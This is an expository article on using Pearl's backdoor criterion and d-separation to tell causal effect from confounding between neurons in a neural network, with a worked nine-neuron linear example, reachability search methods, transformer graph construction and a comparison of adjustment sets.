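# Using the backdoor criterion to separate cause from correlation between two neurons

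## What a confounded pair of neurons is

The backdoor criterion is a graphical test for deciding which variables to hold fixed when estimating, from observations alone, how much one variable affects another. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, devised it in the early 1990s for non-experimental data. It also applies to the inside of an artificial neural network. Researchers in interpretability, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, often find two parts of a network whose values rise and fall together. The criterion gives them a way to separate the effect of one part on the other from the effect of something earlier on both.

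A neural network consists of many small units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum before passing the result on. The number a neuron produces on a given input is its activation. The neurons in the first layer, called input neurons, hold the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The neurons in the last layer, called output neurons, hold the network's answer. In a feedforward network, numbers travel only from earlier layers to later ones. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, so the same input always produces the same activations.

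Suppose we want to know how much changing an upstream neuron X in such a network changes a downstream neuron Y. If we run the network on ten thousand inputs and plot the two activations against each other, we may see an upward slope. This may be because X feeds into Y, or because an earlier neuron or some property of the data influences both, so that they would move together even if X had no connection to Y. Often both are true. A variable is a common cause, or confounder, if it influences X and also influences Y by at least one route that does not pass through X. A pair with a common cause is a confounded pair, and its slope is generally a wrong estimate of how much changing X changes Y.

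### A small network with known numbers

How wrong the slope is depends on the weights, and a network small enough to work out by hand makes the size of the error plain. It has nine neurons. Four of them, A, C, D and F, are input neurons. The other five follow these rules:

- X = A + C
- H = C + D
- S = A + D
- M = 0.4X + F
- Y = M + H

X and Y are the pair under study. S sends no input to either of them and matters only for choosing which neurons to hold fixed.

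A property of the data, U, drives both A and C. If the inputs were photographs, U might be the overall brightness of the scene, and A and C two of the pixels. A and C each have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.5. This happens, for example, if U has variance 0.5 and A and C each equal U plus their own independent noise of variance 0.5. D and F also have variance 1 and are independent of each other and of the other inputs. All the inputs have mean zero and follow a normal distribution, so the average of Y at each value of X lies on a straight line.

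Real neurons are rarely this simple. These only compute sums, with no nonlinear activation function, and F and H each skip a layer on their way to M and Y. Many modern networks have such skip connections, and an extra neuron that copies a value would restore strict layering. Because the example is so simple, we can know the right answer before trying to estimate it.

### The network as a structural causal model

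A causal graph is a diagram with no cycles in which an arrow runs from each variable to those it directly helps determine. In the small network, the arrows follow the equations: A and C point to X, C and D to H, A and D to S, X and F to M, M and H to Y, and U to A and C. No arrow runs from X to Y, but X affects Y through M. *Causal Diagrams* (2017), a reference article for statisticians, calls a route that follows the arrows from tail to head a directed path. If a directed path leads from X to Y, then in its terms Y is a descendant of X and X is a cause of Y.

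In most fields, investigators have to supply the arrows from background knowledge, and critics can dispute every one. This is less of a problem for a neural network because every feedforward network has a corresponding structural causal model, as *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) states in Proposition 1. Such a model consists of the variables to explain, a set of outside variables, a probability distribution over the outside variables, and a function for each explained variable that computes it from the outside variables and its parents (the variables with arrows into it).

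The proof takes a few lines. Each neuron beyond the first layer is, by construction, a function of neurons in the previous layer, so the network's formulas serve as the model's functions. The weights fix these functions, so nobody has to infer them. Each input neuron is a function of outside variables, which stand for whatever process generated the data.

Chance therefore enters only through the inputs. In the general form of the model, each equation may have its own random disturbance, which is the sum of the small influences the investigator left out. The equations for neurons after the first layer have no such disturbance, so the inputs determine every activation in the network. This is not a problem here, but it makes estimating an effect from recordings much harder.

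One step of the proof assumes that each input neuron has its own independent outside variable, in which case A and C could not covary. Elsewhere in the paper, Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume only that input neurons do not cause one another, and they allow a shared outside cause to move several of them together. They illustrate this with neighbouring pixels, which tend to match because the same scene produced both, though someone could paint over one without changing the other. The running example uses this broader assumption, with U as the shared cause. The argument about later layers is the same under either assumption.

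### Observing X and setting X

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to x from outside. It cuts every arrow into X and leaves the rest of the network running. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) describes this as deleting the equation for X and substituting x for X in the others. Pearl credits the idea to Strotz and Wold (1960). The 1995 paper writes set(x), but do(x) is now the usual form. In a neural network, a programmer can intervene by pausing the computation, overwriting one activation and letting the later layers run. Activation patching, a standard interpretability tool, works this way.

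Two averages now need to be kept apart:

- E[Y | X = x] is the average of Y over those inputs on which X happens to equal x.
- E[Y | do(X = x)] is the average of Y over all inputs, with X overwritten by x on every one of them.

Pearl argued that much of the long quarrel over causal models in statistics came from the lack of any standard notation for this difference.

In the small network the second average is easy to find. Start with a single input on which A and C are both 1 and D and F are both 0. Then X = 2, H = 1, M = 0.8 and Y = 1.8. Now overwrite X with 3. M rises to 1.2. H stays at 1, because H depends on C and nobody has touched C. So Y = 2.2, a gain of 0.4 for a rise of 1 in X. Any other input gives the same gain, since the network only adds and multiplies by constants. With a curve in it, or with two activations multiplied together, the gain would differ from input to input, and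 for that reason the definition uses an average. Chattopadhyay and colleagues define the average causal effect of a variable that takes the values 0 and 1 as E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = 0)]. The same difference here is 0.4, and in general

E[Y | do(X = x)] = 0.4x,

because C, D and F average zero and an intervention on X can alter only X's descendants.

The slope that a researcher would get from recorded activations is something else. The regression slope of Y on X is their covariance divided by the variance of X. The variance of X = A + C is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3. To find the covariance, write Y out in full:

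Y = 0.4X + C + D + F.

The term 0.4X contributes 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 to the covariance with X. The term C contributes its covariance with A + C, which is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. D and F contribute nothing because neither is connected to X. The total is 2.7, so the slope is 2.7 / 3 = 0.9, more than twice the effect of 0.4.

The table works through the case x = 3.

| Average of | Over inputs where X happens to be 3 | Over all inputs, with X set to 3 |
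|---|---|---|
| C | 1.5 | 0 |
| H | 1.5 | 0 |
| M | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Y | 2.7 | 1.2 |

A and C are both high, averaging about 1.5 each, on the unusual inputs where X reaches 3 without being overwritten. The high C also raises H, which raises Y. Overwriting X doesn't change C, so it doesn't produce this additional increase in Y. M is the same in both columns because it responds to X's value regardless of how that value came about.

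### Where the extra 0.5 comes from

Statisticians have a formula for the gap, which they call omitted-variable bias. When a regression leaves out a variable that matters,

slope of Y on X = effect of X on Y + (effect of the omitted variable on Y outside X) × (slope of the omitted variable on X).

The omitted variable is C. With X held fixed, raising C by 1 raises H by 1 and so raises Y by 1. The slope of C on X is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. The formula gives 0.4 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.9, as expected.

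A substitution shows why the formula holds. Split C into a part that follows X and a remainder: C = 0.5X + e, where e works out as half the difference between C and A and has no correlation with X. Put this into the equation for Y:

Y = 0.4X + 0.5X + e + D + F.

Everything after the first two terms is uncorrelated with X, so a regression of Y on X alone gives a coefficient of 0.9. More data would only make that estimate more precise.

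The product in the formula is zero if either factor is zero, so an input neuron contributes to the error only if it is correlated with X and affects Y when X is fixed. Only C meets both conditions. D and F affect Y but are not correlated with X, while A is correlated with X but has no effect on Y once X is fixed. U makes A and C move together and is a common cause of X and Y, but in this example it adds nothing to the size of the error. If A and C were independent, the variance of X would be 2 and its covariance with C would be 1, so the slope of C on X would still be 0.5. C is enough to confound X and Y because it feeds both X and H.

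Changing the weights gives the other cases. Without the connection from X to M, X has no effect on Y, but the slope is still 0.5. Without the connection from H to Y, the slope is 0.4, which is correct. If H's contribution is negative, so that Y = M − H, the slope is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. Someone who relied on the recordings would then report that X slightly suppresses Y, when raising X actually raises Y.

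A trained network can show the same thing. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one value at a time, to sort sequences into two classes. The first three values were scattered around 1 in one class and around −1 in the other, and the rest were noise. The network classified 98.94 per cent of sequences correctly, so its output had to correlate with the third value. Integrated Gradients, a common method for dividing credit for an output among inputs, gave the third value a positive share, while the team's own causal estimate gave it zero.

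They then replaced one of the three values at a time with random noise and ran a million sequences. Replacing the first value changed 1,956 predictions, replacing the second changed 9, and replacing the third changed none. Even the first count is tiny, presumably because the network could still get the class from the second value, so a count of zero is weaker evidence than it seems. The test error is more persuasive. It was 0.01059 with the third value replaced, the same as with nothing replaced, and slightly higher with either of the others replaced. The class of the sequence corresponds to U here, and the whole association between the third input and the output appears to be confounding.

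### Backdoor paths

A path in the causal graph is any chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way each arrow points. A backdoor path is a path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. Pearl explains the name by picturing such a path as entering X through the back door. The extra 0.5 comes through the backdoor path X ← C → H → Y. The real effect of 0.4 comes through X → M → Y, which is not a backdoor path because it begins with an arrow out of X.

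We can remove this confounding by holding fixed a variable that blocks the backdoor path but not the path through M. Among inputs with the same value of C, X gives no information about C, and differences in H no longer correlate with differences in X. The example has other backdoor paths, and holding some neurons fixed would distort the estimate of X's effect, so we need an exact rule for choosing what to hold fixed. The formal criterion provides one.

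Pearl first published the criterion in 1993, in a four-page comment on *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems*, by Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues (1993). In the 1995 *Biometrika* paper, he set it out at length and proved that adjusting for a set of variables that passes the test yields the causal effect. Statisticians already had a condition for when such an adjustment works, called ignorability, but applying it meant judging whether certain unobservable what-if outcomes were independent of the treatment. With Pearl's criterion, an investigator inspects the diagram instead.

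In his opening example, fumigants may increase oat yields by killing eelworms, but farmers insist on choosing which plots to fumigate. They base the choice on last year's eelworm population, which also affects this year's. Last year's population plays roughly the role of C, with the fumigant as X and the yield as Y.

### Why adjust when one could intervene

Anyone with a network's weights and a computer can overwrite X and measure how Y changes. The result doesn't depend on having listed the backdoor paths correctly, so there should be a reason to estimate the effect from recordings by adjustment instead.

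Sometimes a researcher has only logged activations from a model, because its developer has withdrawn it or does not let outsiders access it. The researcher then cannot run an experiment, and must either adjust for confounding or leave the question unanswered.

Saving computation can be another reason to use adjustment. Chattopadhyay and colleagues point out that the direct method needs at least n runs of the network for each value forced on a neuron, where n is the number of inputs to average over. Each set of runs shows the response of every downstream neuron, so the number of runs grows with the number of upstream neurons, not the number of pairs. Even so, 100,000 upstream neurons with five forced values each and 10,000 inputs would take five billion runs. Recording all the activations takes only 10,000 runs, and every later estimate can be calculated from the stored values. A researcher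 might screen all the pairs by adjustment and run experiments only on those that look interesting.

The hardest reason to assess is that forced values may be unnatural. Suppose A and C are both −1, so that X would be −2, and someone sets X to 3. M now has the value that goes with high A and C, while H still has the value that goes with low C. For X to reach 3 without intervention while C is −1, A would have to be 4, about five standard deviations above its usual level for such inputs. This does no harm in the linear example, because the gain is 0.4 everywhere. In a nonlinear network, Y's response to a combination that never occurred in training may reveal little about how the network works on ordinary data. An adjusted estimate can avoid the problem if it compares only activations that occurred together on real inputs. But if X never varies once the other neurons are fixed, the recordings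 contain nothing to compare.

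## Drawing the network's causal graph and listing the backdoor paths

The backdoor criterion applies to a causal graph, so we have to draw the graph first. The small network's graph has ten nodes, one for each of nine neurons and one for a property of the data. The network's equations give nearly every arrow between them. A large trained network also has an equation for everything it computes, but we have to decide which of its many quantities to treat as variables.

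### Choosing the nodes

A node can be any quantity that takes one value each time the network runs. In a simple feedforward network, the neurons are the obvious candidates. Most language models are transformers, which offer other choices. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which contains ordinary neurons.

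According to *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal methods in interpretability, neurons are a natural choice because they are small units and a program can easily go through all of them. Their major disadvantage is polysemanticity, meaning a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. This doesn't make the causal graph wrong, and we can still estimate how much changing X changes Y, but we may be unable to describe what X represents.

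A transformer computes each neuron's activation again at every token position, so each node in the graph has to be a neuron at one position. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts the same neuron at two positions as two nodes. This makes the graph much bigger. For a model with 30 layers of 10,000 neurons, a text of 100 tokens gives 30 million nodes instead of 300,000. Averaging each neuron over the whole text would bring the number back down, but it would also mix up cause and effect, because in most language models information moves only forward through the text. X at the eighth token can affect Y at the ninth but not at the third.

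Attention heads are the parallel units that make up an attention block. A model has far fewer heads than neurons, which keeps the graph small, but heads are almost always polysemantic too. A head also outputs a vector, so "raising X by 1" is undefined until we pick a direction. According to the survey, when researchers ablate a head (switch it off), other heads sometimes compensate. The causal graph remains valid because this compensation travels along arrows from the ablated head to later ones. It counts as part of the ablated head's total effect on Y, so a head can contribute a lot to Y directly and still have a total effect near zero.

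Sparse autoencoder features are a third option. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that researchers train to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write an activation vector x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε,

where each v is the direction of a feature, each f is a number for how active that feature is, b is a constant and ε is the error, the part of x that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. The f's can serve as nodes, and crowdworkers in their study rated features as significantly more interpretable than neurons.

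But the error term ε also has to be a node. It held between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance, and later layers take in all of x, including ε, so a graph without it could be missing a common cause of X and Y. Marks and colleagues severely disrupted the model when they removed the error terms from the main pathway between layers. Arora and colleagues list other drawbacks. One concept can be split over several features, and a specific feature can absorb cases that a general one should cover. The method also requires training the autoencoders.

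It is less clear than it was in 2024 whether features are worth these drawbacks. Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia-70M, a small language model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. Fewer than 100 nodes in a graph of features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while a graph of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. On a similar task with the much larger Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues got nearly all of the performance from about 200 neurons. They used a better method for scoring each neuron's importance, and they defined neurons as the activations inside the MLP block, whereas earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the block's output vector. This definition alone made the neuron graphs about 100 times smaller. The two studies' counts aren't directly comparable because they used different models, but in the later study neurons did about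 as well as features. For estimating the effect of one given unit on another, neurons also have the advantage that the network itself computes them, so there is no error term.

### Taking the arrows from the architecture

An arrow runs from P to Q if the formula for Q uses P directly, with a nonzero weight. Training rarely leaves a weight at exactly zero, so an ordinary layer usually has an arrow from each of its neurons to every neuron in the next layer. Leaving out an arrow because its weight is tiny can hide a backdoor path. This is riskier than including an unnecessary arrow, which only adds paths to check.

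In the small network, the arrow H → Y skips a layer, so someone who drew arrows only between neighbouring layers would leave it out. Every backdoor path between X and Y ends with that arrow, so they would find no confounding and report the slope of 0.9 as the effect, when the true effect is 0.4.

In a transformer almost everything skips layers. Each block adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. In the notation of Arora and colleagues, the stream after layer i is

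r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾,

where a is the output of the attention block and m the output of the MLP block. The sum begins with the embedding, the vector that stands for the token. Every later block takes in the running sum, so an arrow runs from each block to every later block and to the network's output. Attention adds arrows to later positions in the text.

Two operations create arrows that a search for nonzero weights could miss. Llama 3 rescales the stream by dividing each coordinate by the root mean square of all of them, so a change in any coordinate slightly changes every other one. And an attention head combines information from different positions using weights it recomputes for each input. Arora and colleagues freeze these attention weights when they score the importance of neurons, so that scoring takes little computation. But a causal graph needs to include the arrows that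 run through these weights, because overwriting X can change how much a later head attends to each position.

Trained weights stay the same for every input, so they are constants in the equations, like the 0.4 in M = 0.4X + F, and don't get nodes. Training shaped the weights of both X and Y, but a common cause must vary between observations to make two activations rise and fall together, and the trained weights don't. Training would belong in the graph if we pooled recordings from several checkpoints or several trained copies of the network, since the weights would then differ between observations.

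### Adding the causes of the data

The architecture gives no arrows among the input neurons, but inputs usually correlate. We represent these correlations by adding shared causes outside the network, such as U in the example, which has arrows U → A and U → C. We rarely know what all these causes are, so a cautious graph has a shared cause behind every pair of input neurons unless we have reason to think the two are independent. Many diagrams shorten A ← U → C to a double-headed arrow, A ↔ C. Wienöbst, van der Zander and Liśkiewicz (2022), in *Linear-Time Algorithms for Front-Door Adjustment in Causal Graphs*, treat the two notations as interchangeable.

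Inputs can also cause one another. A writer chooses each word based on the words before it, so arrows should run from earlier tokens to later ones. When a language model generates text, each token it produces becomes its next input, which adds more arrows. Chattopadhyay and colleagues discuss this feedback in recurrent networks. A recurrent network drawn with one copy of each neuron contains loops, which a causal graph cannot have. Drawing a new copy for each time step removes the loops, but an arrow remains from the output at one step to the input at the next. We can omit that arrow if we run the network on finished text, because overwriting an activation can't change text that already exists.

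### Network outcomes and outcomes in the world

So far Y has been a neuron that the network computes, so a cause of the data can affect Y only through the input neurons. In the example, every route from U to Y passes through A or C. This helps a lot because we can record every input neuron even if we don't know what U is.

Now suppose the downstream variable is a label, L, that someone records for each photograph's overall brightness. For simplicity, assume the labels are exactly right, so L = U. The covariance of X with L is then 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the slope of L on X is 1/3. The effect of X on L is zero, because overwriting an activation in the network doesn't change a photograph's label. The whole slope comes from the backdoor paths X ← A ← U → L and X ← C ← U → L, which go from U to L outside the network.

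Some outcomes in the world depend on the network. If a hospital uses a network's reading of a scan to choose a treatment, an activation in the network can affect whether the patient recovers. The severity of the illness affects the scan and directly affects recovery, so the graph needs arrows from severity to both the inputs and recovery.

Loss and accuracy compare the network's output with a label, so a cause of the data may affect them through the label. They are easy to put in the wrong group because they look like properties of the network alone. The log-probability of "are" minus the log-probability of "is", which Marks and colleagues give as an example of a metric, depends only on the network's output.

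### When a path is open

After drawing the graph, we use the rules of d-separation to find which paths can carry an association. For each node between the two ends of a path, we check how the arrows connect it to its neighbours on that path. There are three possible arrangements.

| Arrangement | Name | Q left free | Q held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P → Q → R | chain | open | closed |
| P ← Q → R | fork | open | closed |
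| P → Q ← R | collider | closed | open |

The small network has all three. U → C → H is a chain, and the covariance of U and H is 0.5. If we hold C fixed, H varies only with D, which is independent of U, so the covariance falls to zero. X ← C → H is a fork, and the covariance of X and H is 1.5. This also falls to zero when we hold C fixed, because only A and D then vary, and they are independent.

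By contrast, conditioning on a collider can create an association between independent variables. In A → S ← D, where S = A + D, the input neurons A and D are independent even though both feed into S. But if we look only at inputs on which S = 0, D must equal −A, so the correlation between A and D is −1.

Holding a descendant of a collider fixed has a similar effect. Suppose the network had another neuron, T = S + G, where G is an additional independent input neuron with variance 1. Fixing T gives partial information about S, so the correlation between A and D becomes −0.5.

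A path is open if it is open at every node between its two ends, and closed otherwise. A set of variables Z d-separates X from Y if holding Z fixed closes every path between them. X and Y are then independent given Z.

Whether a node is a collider depends on the path. An epidemiological example in *Separators and Adjustment Sets in Causal Graphs*, by van der Zander, Liśkiewicz and Textor (2018), concerns the effect of low education on diabetes. Family income influences both a person's education and whether their mother has diabetes, and the mother's diabetes influences the person's own risk. The mother's genetic risk influences her own diabetes and her child's. On the path

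low education ← family income → mother's diabetes → diabetes,

the mother's diabetes is part of a chain. On the path

low education ← family income → mother's diabetes ← mother's genetic risk → diabetes,

it is a collider. Holding it fixed closes one path and opens the other. We therefore have to mark colliders separately on every path.

### Listing the backdoor paths of the small network

In a small graph we can find all the backdoor paths by hand:

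1. Start at X, pick an arrow that points into it, and move to the node that the arrow comes from.
2. Move along any arrow, in either direction, to a node that is not yet on the path.
3. On reaching Y, write the path down. At a dead end, go back to the last node with an arrow still to try.
4. When every continuation has been tried, do the same for the next arrow into X.
5. Mark the colliders on each path. While we hold nothing fixed, a path with a collider is closed and a path without one is open.

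Two arrows point into X, from C and from A. From C we can go to H and then straight to Y, which gives the path X ← C → H → Y. From H we can also go back to D and on through S, A and U, but this is a dead end because U leads only to A and C, which are already on the path. A second path goes from C back to U, then through A, S, D and H to Y. Starting with A gives two more paths, one through S and one through U. No backdoor path goes through M, because M can be reached only from X, F and Y, and F leads nowhere else.

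| Backdoor path | Collider | Status with nothing held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| X ← C → H → Y | none | open |
| X ← A ← U → C → H → Y | none | open |
| X ← A → S ← D → H → Y | S | closed |
| X ← C ← U → A → S ← D → H → Y | S | closed |

In a linear network we can also work out how much each path adds to the slope. The backdoor paths contribute 1.5 to the covariance of X and Y. Of this, 1 comes from X ← C → H → Y and equals the variance of C, and 0.5 comes from X ← A ← U → C → H → Y and equals the variance of U. The paths through S add nothing. Dividing these two contributions by the variance of X, which is 3, gives 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to the 0.5 by which the slope of 0.9 exceeds the effect.

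The shared cause U opens a second path, but it also raises the variance of X from 2 to 3, which reduces the contribution of X ← C → H → Y from 1/2 to 1/3. In this example, the second path happens to add exactly as much error as that reduction removes, so the total error stays the same.

### Why listing fails in a transformer

The number of paths grows exponentially when each component feeds every later one. Suppose such a network has k components between an early component E and a late component Y. A directed path from E to Y can include or skip each of the k components, so there are 2ᵏ directed paths. With two components in between, P and Q, the four paths are E → Y, E → P → Y, E → Q → Y and E → P → Q → Y.

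The same count appears in research on residual networks, the image-recognition networks that popularized skip connections. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) introduced the view of these networks as collections of many paths. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) counts 2ⁿ paths for n blocks, so deleting one block removes half of them.

A transformer with 32 layers has 64 blocks, counting attention and MLP blocks separately. Let E be the embedding and X a neuron in one of the MLP blocks, drawn as its own node. Since E feeds X, each of the 2⁶⁴ routes from E to Y through the blocks completes a backdoor path X ← E → … → Y. That is about 18 billion billion paths, all open, and a computer listing a billion per second would need nearly 600 years to list them. This count excludes paths that change direction again after E.

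The list must include long paths as well as short ones, because d-separation requires every path to be closed. The 2016 work on residual networks found that only relatively short paths contributed gradient (the signal that adjusts the weights) during training, and that deleting layers had only a modest effect on performance. These findings are evidence about how much a typical path matters in one kind of network, and they don't show that a particular long path between X and Y can be ignored.

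### Testing a set with a reachability search

We can check whether a proposed set Z blocks all the backdoor paths without listing them. We first delete every arrow that leaves X. This removes all the paths that start with an arrow out of X, including those that carry its effect, so the paths that remain between X and Y are exactly the backdoor paths. As van der Zander and colleagues explain, Z blocks every backdoor path if and only if it d-separates X from Y in this reduced graph. This holds when Z contains no descendants of X, which the backdoor criterion requires anyway.

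The second step is to find every node that an open path can reach from X. The standard method is the Bayes-Ball algorithm (Shachter, 1998), which follows an imaginary ball as it rolls along the arrows in either direction. At each node, the ball passes through, bounces back or stops, depending only on whether the node is in Z and whether the ball came from a parent or a child.

| The ball arrives from | Node not in Z | Node in Z |
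|---|---|---|
| a child | go on to all parents and children | stop |
| a parent | go on to all children | go back to all parents |

These rules restate d-separation. A ball that arrives from one parent and leaves towards another crosses a collider, so it can pass only if the node is in Z. Every other way through a node is a chain or a fork, so the ball can pass only if the node is not in Z.

We can try this on the small network, with the arrow from X to M deleted. If Z is empty, the ball goes from X to its parent C, then to H and then to Y. It reaches Y, so at least one backdoor path is open.

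If Z contains only C, the ball again goes from X to A and C. It stops at C, but from A it goes on to S and U. It stops at S, which has no children and is not in Z. From U it can go down to C, but C is in Z and sends it back to its parents, and the only parent of C is U. The ball has nowhere new to go and has not reached Y, so holding C fixed closes all four backdoor paths.

If Z contains both C and S, the ball again arrives at S from A. This time S is in Z, so the ball continues to S's other parent, D, and then to H and Y. Adding S to the set has opened the path X ← A → S ← D → H → Y. We can test any set this way, and the next section covers how to choose which sets to test.

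We don't need to check the rule about descendants of colliders separately. Suppose we add the neuron T = S + G again and let Z contain C and T. The ball goes from A to S and on to T. Because T is in Z, the ball bounces back to S. It has now reached S from a child, so it can go up to D and on to Y. Wienöbst and colleagues show that this works in general, as long as we let the ball pass through a node twice. A path can't repeat a node, but the ball has an open route exactly when there is an open path.

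The search is fast because it keeps track of its visits and needs to visit each node at most twice, once from a parent and once from a child, however many paths run through that node. The running time therefore grows in proportion to the number of nodes plus the number of arrows. For the transformer with 64 blocks, the graph of E, X, Y and the blocks has 67 nodes and about 2,200 arrows at a single token position, which a laptop can search in a fraction of a second. If we also store the node from which each visit came, a failed test gives us an open route, which is often what we wanted from the list.

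A graph with a node for every neuron is harder to work with. *Adjustment Identification Distance* (2024) notes that the number of arrows in a dense graph grows with the square of the number of nodes. If a network has 30 layers of 10,000 neurons, and each neuron has an arrow to every neuron in later layers, the graph has more than 40 billion arrows even at one token position.

We can avoid most of these arrows by giving the residual stream its own node after each layer. Each neuron then needs only one arrow from the stream and one back into it, or about 600,000 arrows in total. But the stream becomes a fork between all the neurons that take input from it. The search treats this fork as open unless the stream itself is in Z, even when Z already contains all the terms that sum to the stream and so determines its value. This graph can therefore make the test reject a set that would have worked,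 but it will not make the test accept a set that leaves a backdoor path open.

### Software

Several free programs run these tests. The R package DAGitty includes the algorithms of van der Zander and colleagues and can check a proposed adjustment set. The R package pcalg also has a function for this, though Wienöbst, Weichwald and Henckel (2025), in *Linear-Time Primitives for Algorithm Development in Graphical Causal Inference*, describe it as comparatively slow.

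Their program, CIfly, runs from Python as ciflypy and from R as ciflyr. The user describes a search in a short text file, and the file for d-separation needs only two rules. If two arrowheads meet at the current node, the search may continue only if the node is in Z. In every other case, it may continue only if the node is not in Z. The program returns every node connected to X by an open path, and Z passes if Y is not among them. CIfly also accepts double-headed arrows, so a user can enter A ↔ C without naming the shared cause.

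Some other methods begin with moralization, which joins any two nodes of the causal graph that share a child and then removes all the arrowheads. Van der Zander and colleagues gave a running time for this step that grows with the square of the number of nodes. Wienöbst, Weichwald and Henckel have since proved that moralization is equivalent to multiplying two matrices of zeros and ones, and nobody has found a way to do that in quadratic time. For a graph with hundreds of thousands of neurons, it is better to skip moralization and search the original graph directly.

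Researchers screening many pairs can save more time by testing all downstream neurons together. The method in *Adjustment Identification Distance*, available as a program called gadjid, takes one upstream neuron X and one set Z and returns every Y for which Z is a valid adjustment set. Each run takes time proportional to the size of the graph, and we need only one run for each combination of X and Z, however many downstream neurons we test.

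## Choosing which neurons to adjust for

The reachability search can show whether a set of neurons blocks the backdoor paths. Pearl's criterion adds one more requirement. A set of variables Z satisfies the backdoor criterion for the effect of X on Y if

- no member of Z is a descendant of X, and
- Z blocks every backdoor path between X and Y.

When Z meets both conditions, the adjustment formula gives the effect from recordings alone:

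P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

To apply the backdoor adjustment formula, we sort the recorded inputs into groups that share the same values of Z. Within each group, we find how often Y equals y among the inputs on which X equals x. We then average these frequencies over the groups, weighting each group by its share of all inputs. Because activations are continuous, we replace the sum with an integral. If we only want the average of Y, we replace P(y | x, z) with E[Y | x, z].

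Ordinary conditioning on X = x differs from the adjustment formula only in weighting the groups by P(z | x) instead of P(z). In the small network, let Z contain only C and let x = 3. Y then averages 1.2 + c in the group with C = c. On the inputs where X happens to be 3, C averages 1.5, so ordinary conditioning gives the 2.7 found earlier. Over all inputs, C averages 0, so the adjustment formula gives the correct 1.2.

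### Why the formula holds

Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins (2012), in *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects*, prove the formula using what-if values. Let Yₓ be the value Y would take on a given input if we overwrote X with x. In the small network,

Yₓ = 0.4x + C + D + F.

The distribution of Yₓ over all inputs is what we want, and we can always build it up group by group:

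P(Yₓ = y) = Σ_z P(Yₓ = y | z) P(z).

If Yₓ is independent of X within each group, the inputs on which X already equals x are representative of their group, so we can replace P(Yₓ = y | z) with P(Yₓ = y | x, z). On those inputs, overwriting X with x changes nothing, so Yₓ is the recorded Y. Replacing Yₓ with Y gives the adjustment formula.

The adjustment relies on that independence, which holds when we group the inputs by C, because then only A changes X, and A carries no information about D or F. It fails when we group them by both C and M. F is part of Yₓ and equals M − 0.4X, so when M is fixed within a group, an input with a higher X must have a lower F.

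### Testing sets on the small network

In a linear network, we can find the adjusted slope by regressing Y on X and the members of Z together. To do this by hand, we write Y as a weighted sum of X and the members of Z, plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with all of them. The coefficient of X is the adjusted slope.

| Neurons in Z | Free of X's descendants? | Blocks every backdoor path? | Slope of Y on X |
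|---|---|---|---|
| none | yes | no | 0.9 |
| C | yes | yes | 0.4 |
| H | yes | yes | 0.4 |
| A | yes | no | 1.4 |
| C, S | yes | no | −0.6 |
| C, M | no | yes | 0 |
| A, C | yes | yes | undefined |

To adjust for C, we can use the equation Y = 0.4X + C + D + F as it is, with D + F as the remainder. To adjust for H, we write Y = 0.4X + H + F. Holding H fixed makes C and D dependent, because H is a collider between them, but every path from D to Y passes through H.

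Adjusting for A is worse than not adjusting at all. Substituting C = X − A gives

Y = 1.4X − A + D + F.

Adjusting for A blocks one of the two open backdoor paths, the one through U, but doubles the error from 0.5 to 1. Once A is fixed, every change in X comes from C, which also raises Y through H. Without adjustment, some of the variation in X came from A and did not add this bias. Closing only some of the open paths therefore does not guarantee a better estimate.

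With C and S fixed, X can rise by 1 only if A rises by 1, and S = A + D then forces D down by 1. This lowers H and therefore Y. In symbols, D = S − X + C, so

Y = −0.6X + 2C + S + F.

The estimate now has the wrong sign, so a researcher who began with the correct set and added one more neuron as a precaution would conclude that X suppresses Y.

With C and M fixed, Y = M + C + D no longer depends on X. The whole effect of X passes through M, so holding M fixed removes the effect we were trying to measure. Adjusting for neurons downstream of Y also biases the estimate. Suppose a later neuron R equals Y + G, where G is another independent input with variance 1. Adjusting for C and R gives a slope of about 0.13. Keeping only the inputs that a network classified correctly is a similar mistake if Y affects the classification, because it selects inputs by a descendant of Y.

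With A and C fixed, X = A + C cannot change. The regression has no unique answer, because

Y = aX + (0.4 − a)A + (1.4 − a)C + D + F

is true for every number a. The set passes both conditions of the criterion, but the adjustment formula also needs overlap, meaning that X still varies within the groups. Without it, P(y | x, z) refers to inputs that never occur.

Two rules of thumb would have picked the wrong sets here. The rule "adjust for everything that correlates with both X and Y" would include A and S. Adjusting for everything computed before X would mean including A and C, and X can't vary once both are held fixed. We have to check a set against the graph, then check that X still varies after adjusting for it.

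### Valid sets that fail the criterion

Every set that passes the backdoor criterion is valid in this sense, but some valid sets fail it. Suppose X also feeds a neuron K = X + G, and K sends nothing to Y. The set {H, K} fails the criterion because K is a descendant of X. But Y still equals 0.4X + H + F, and F is unrelated to K, so the slope on X after adjusting for H and K is still 0.4.

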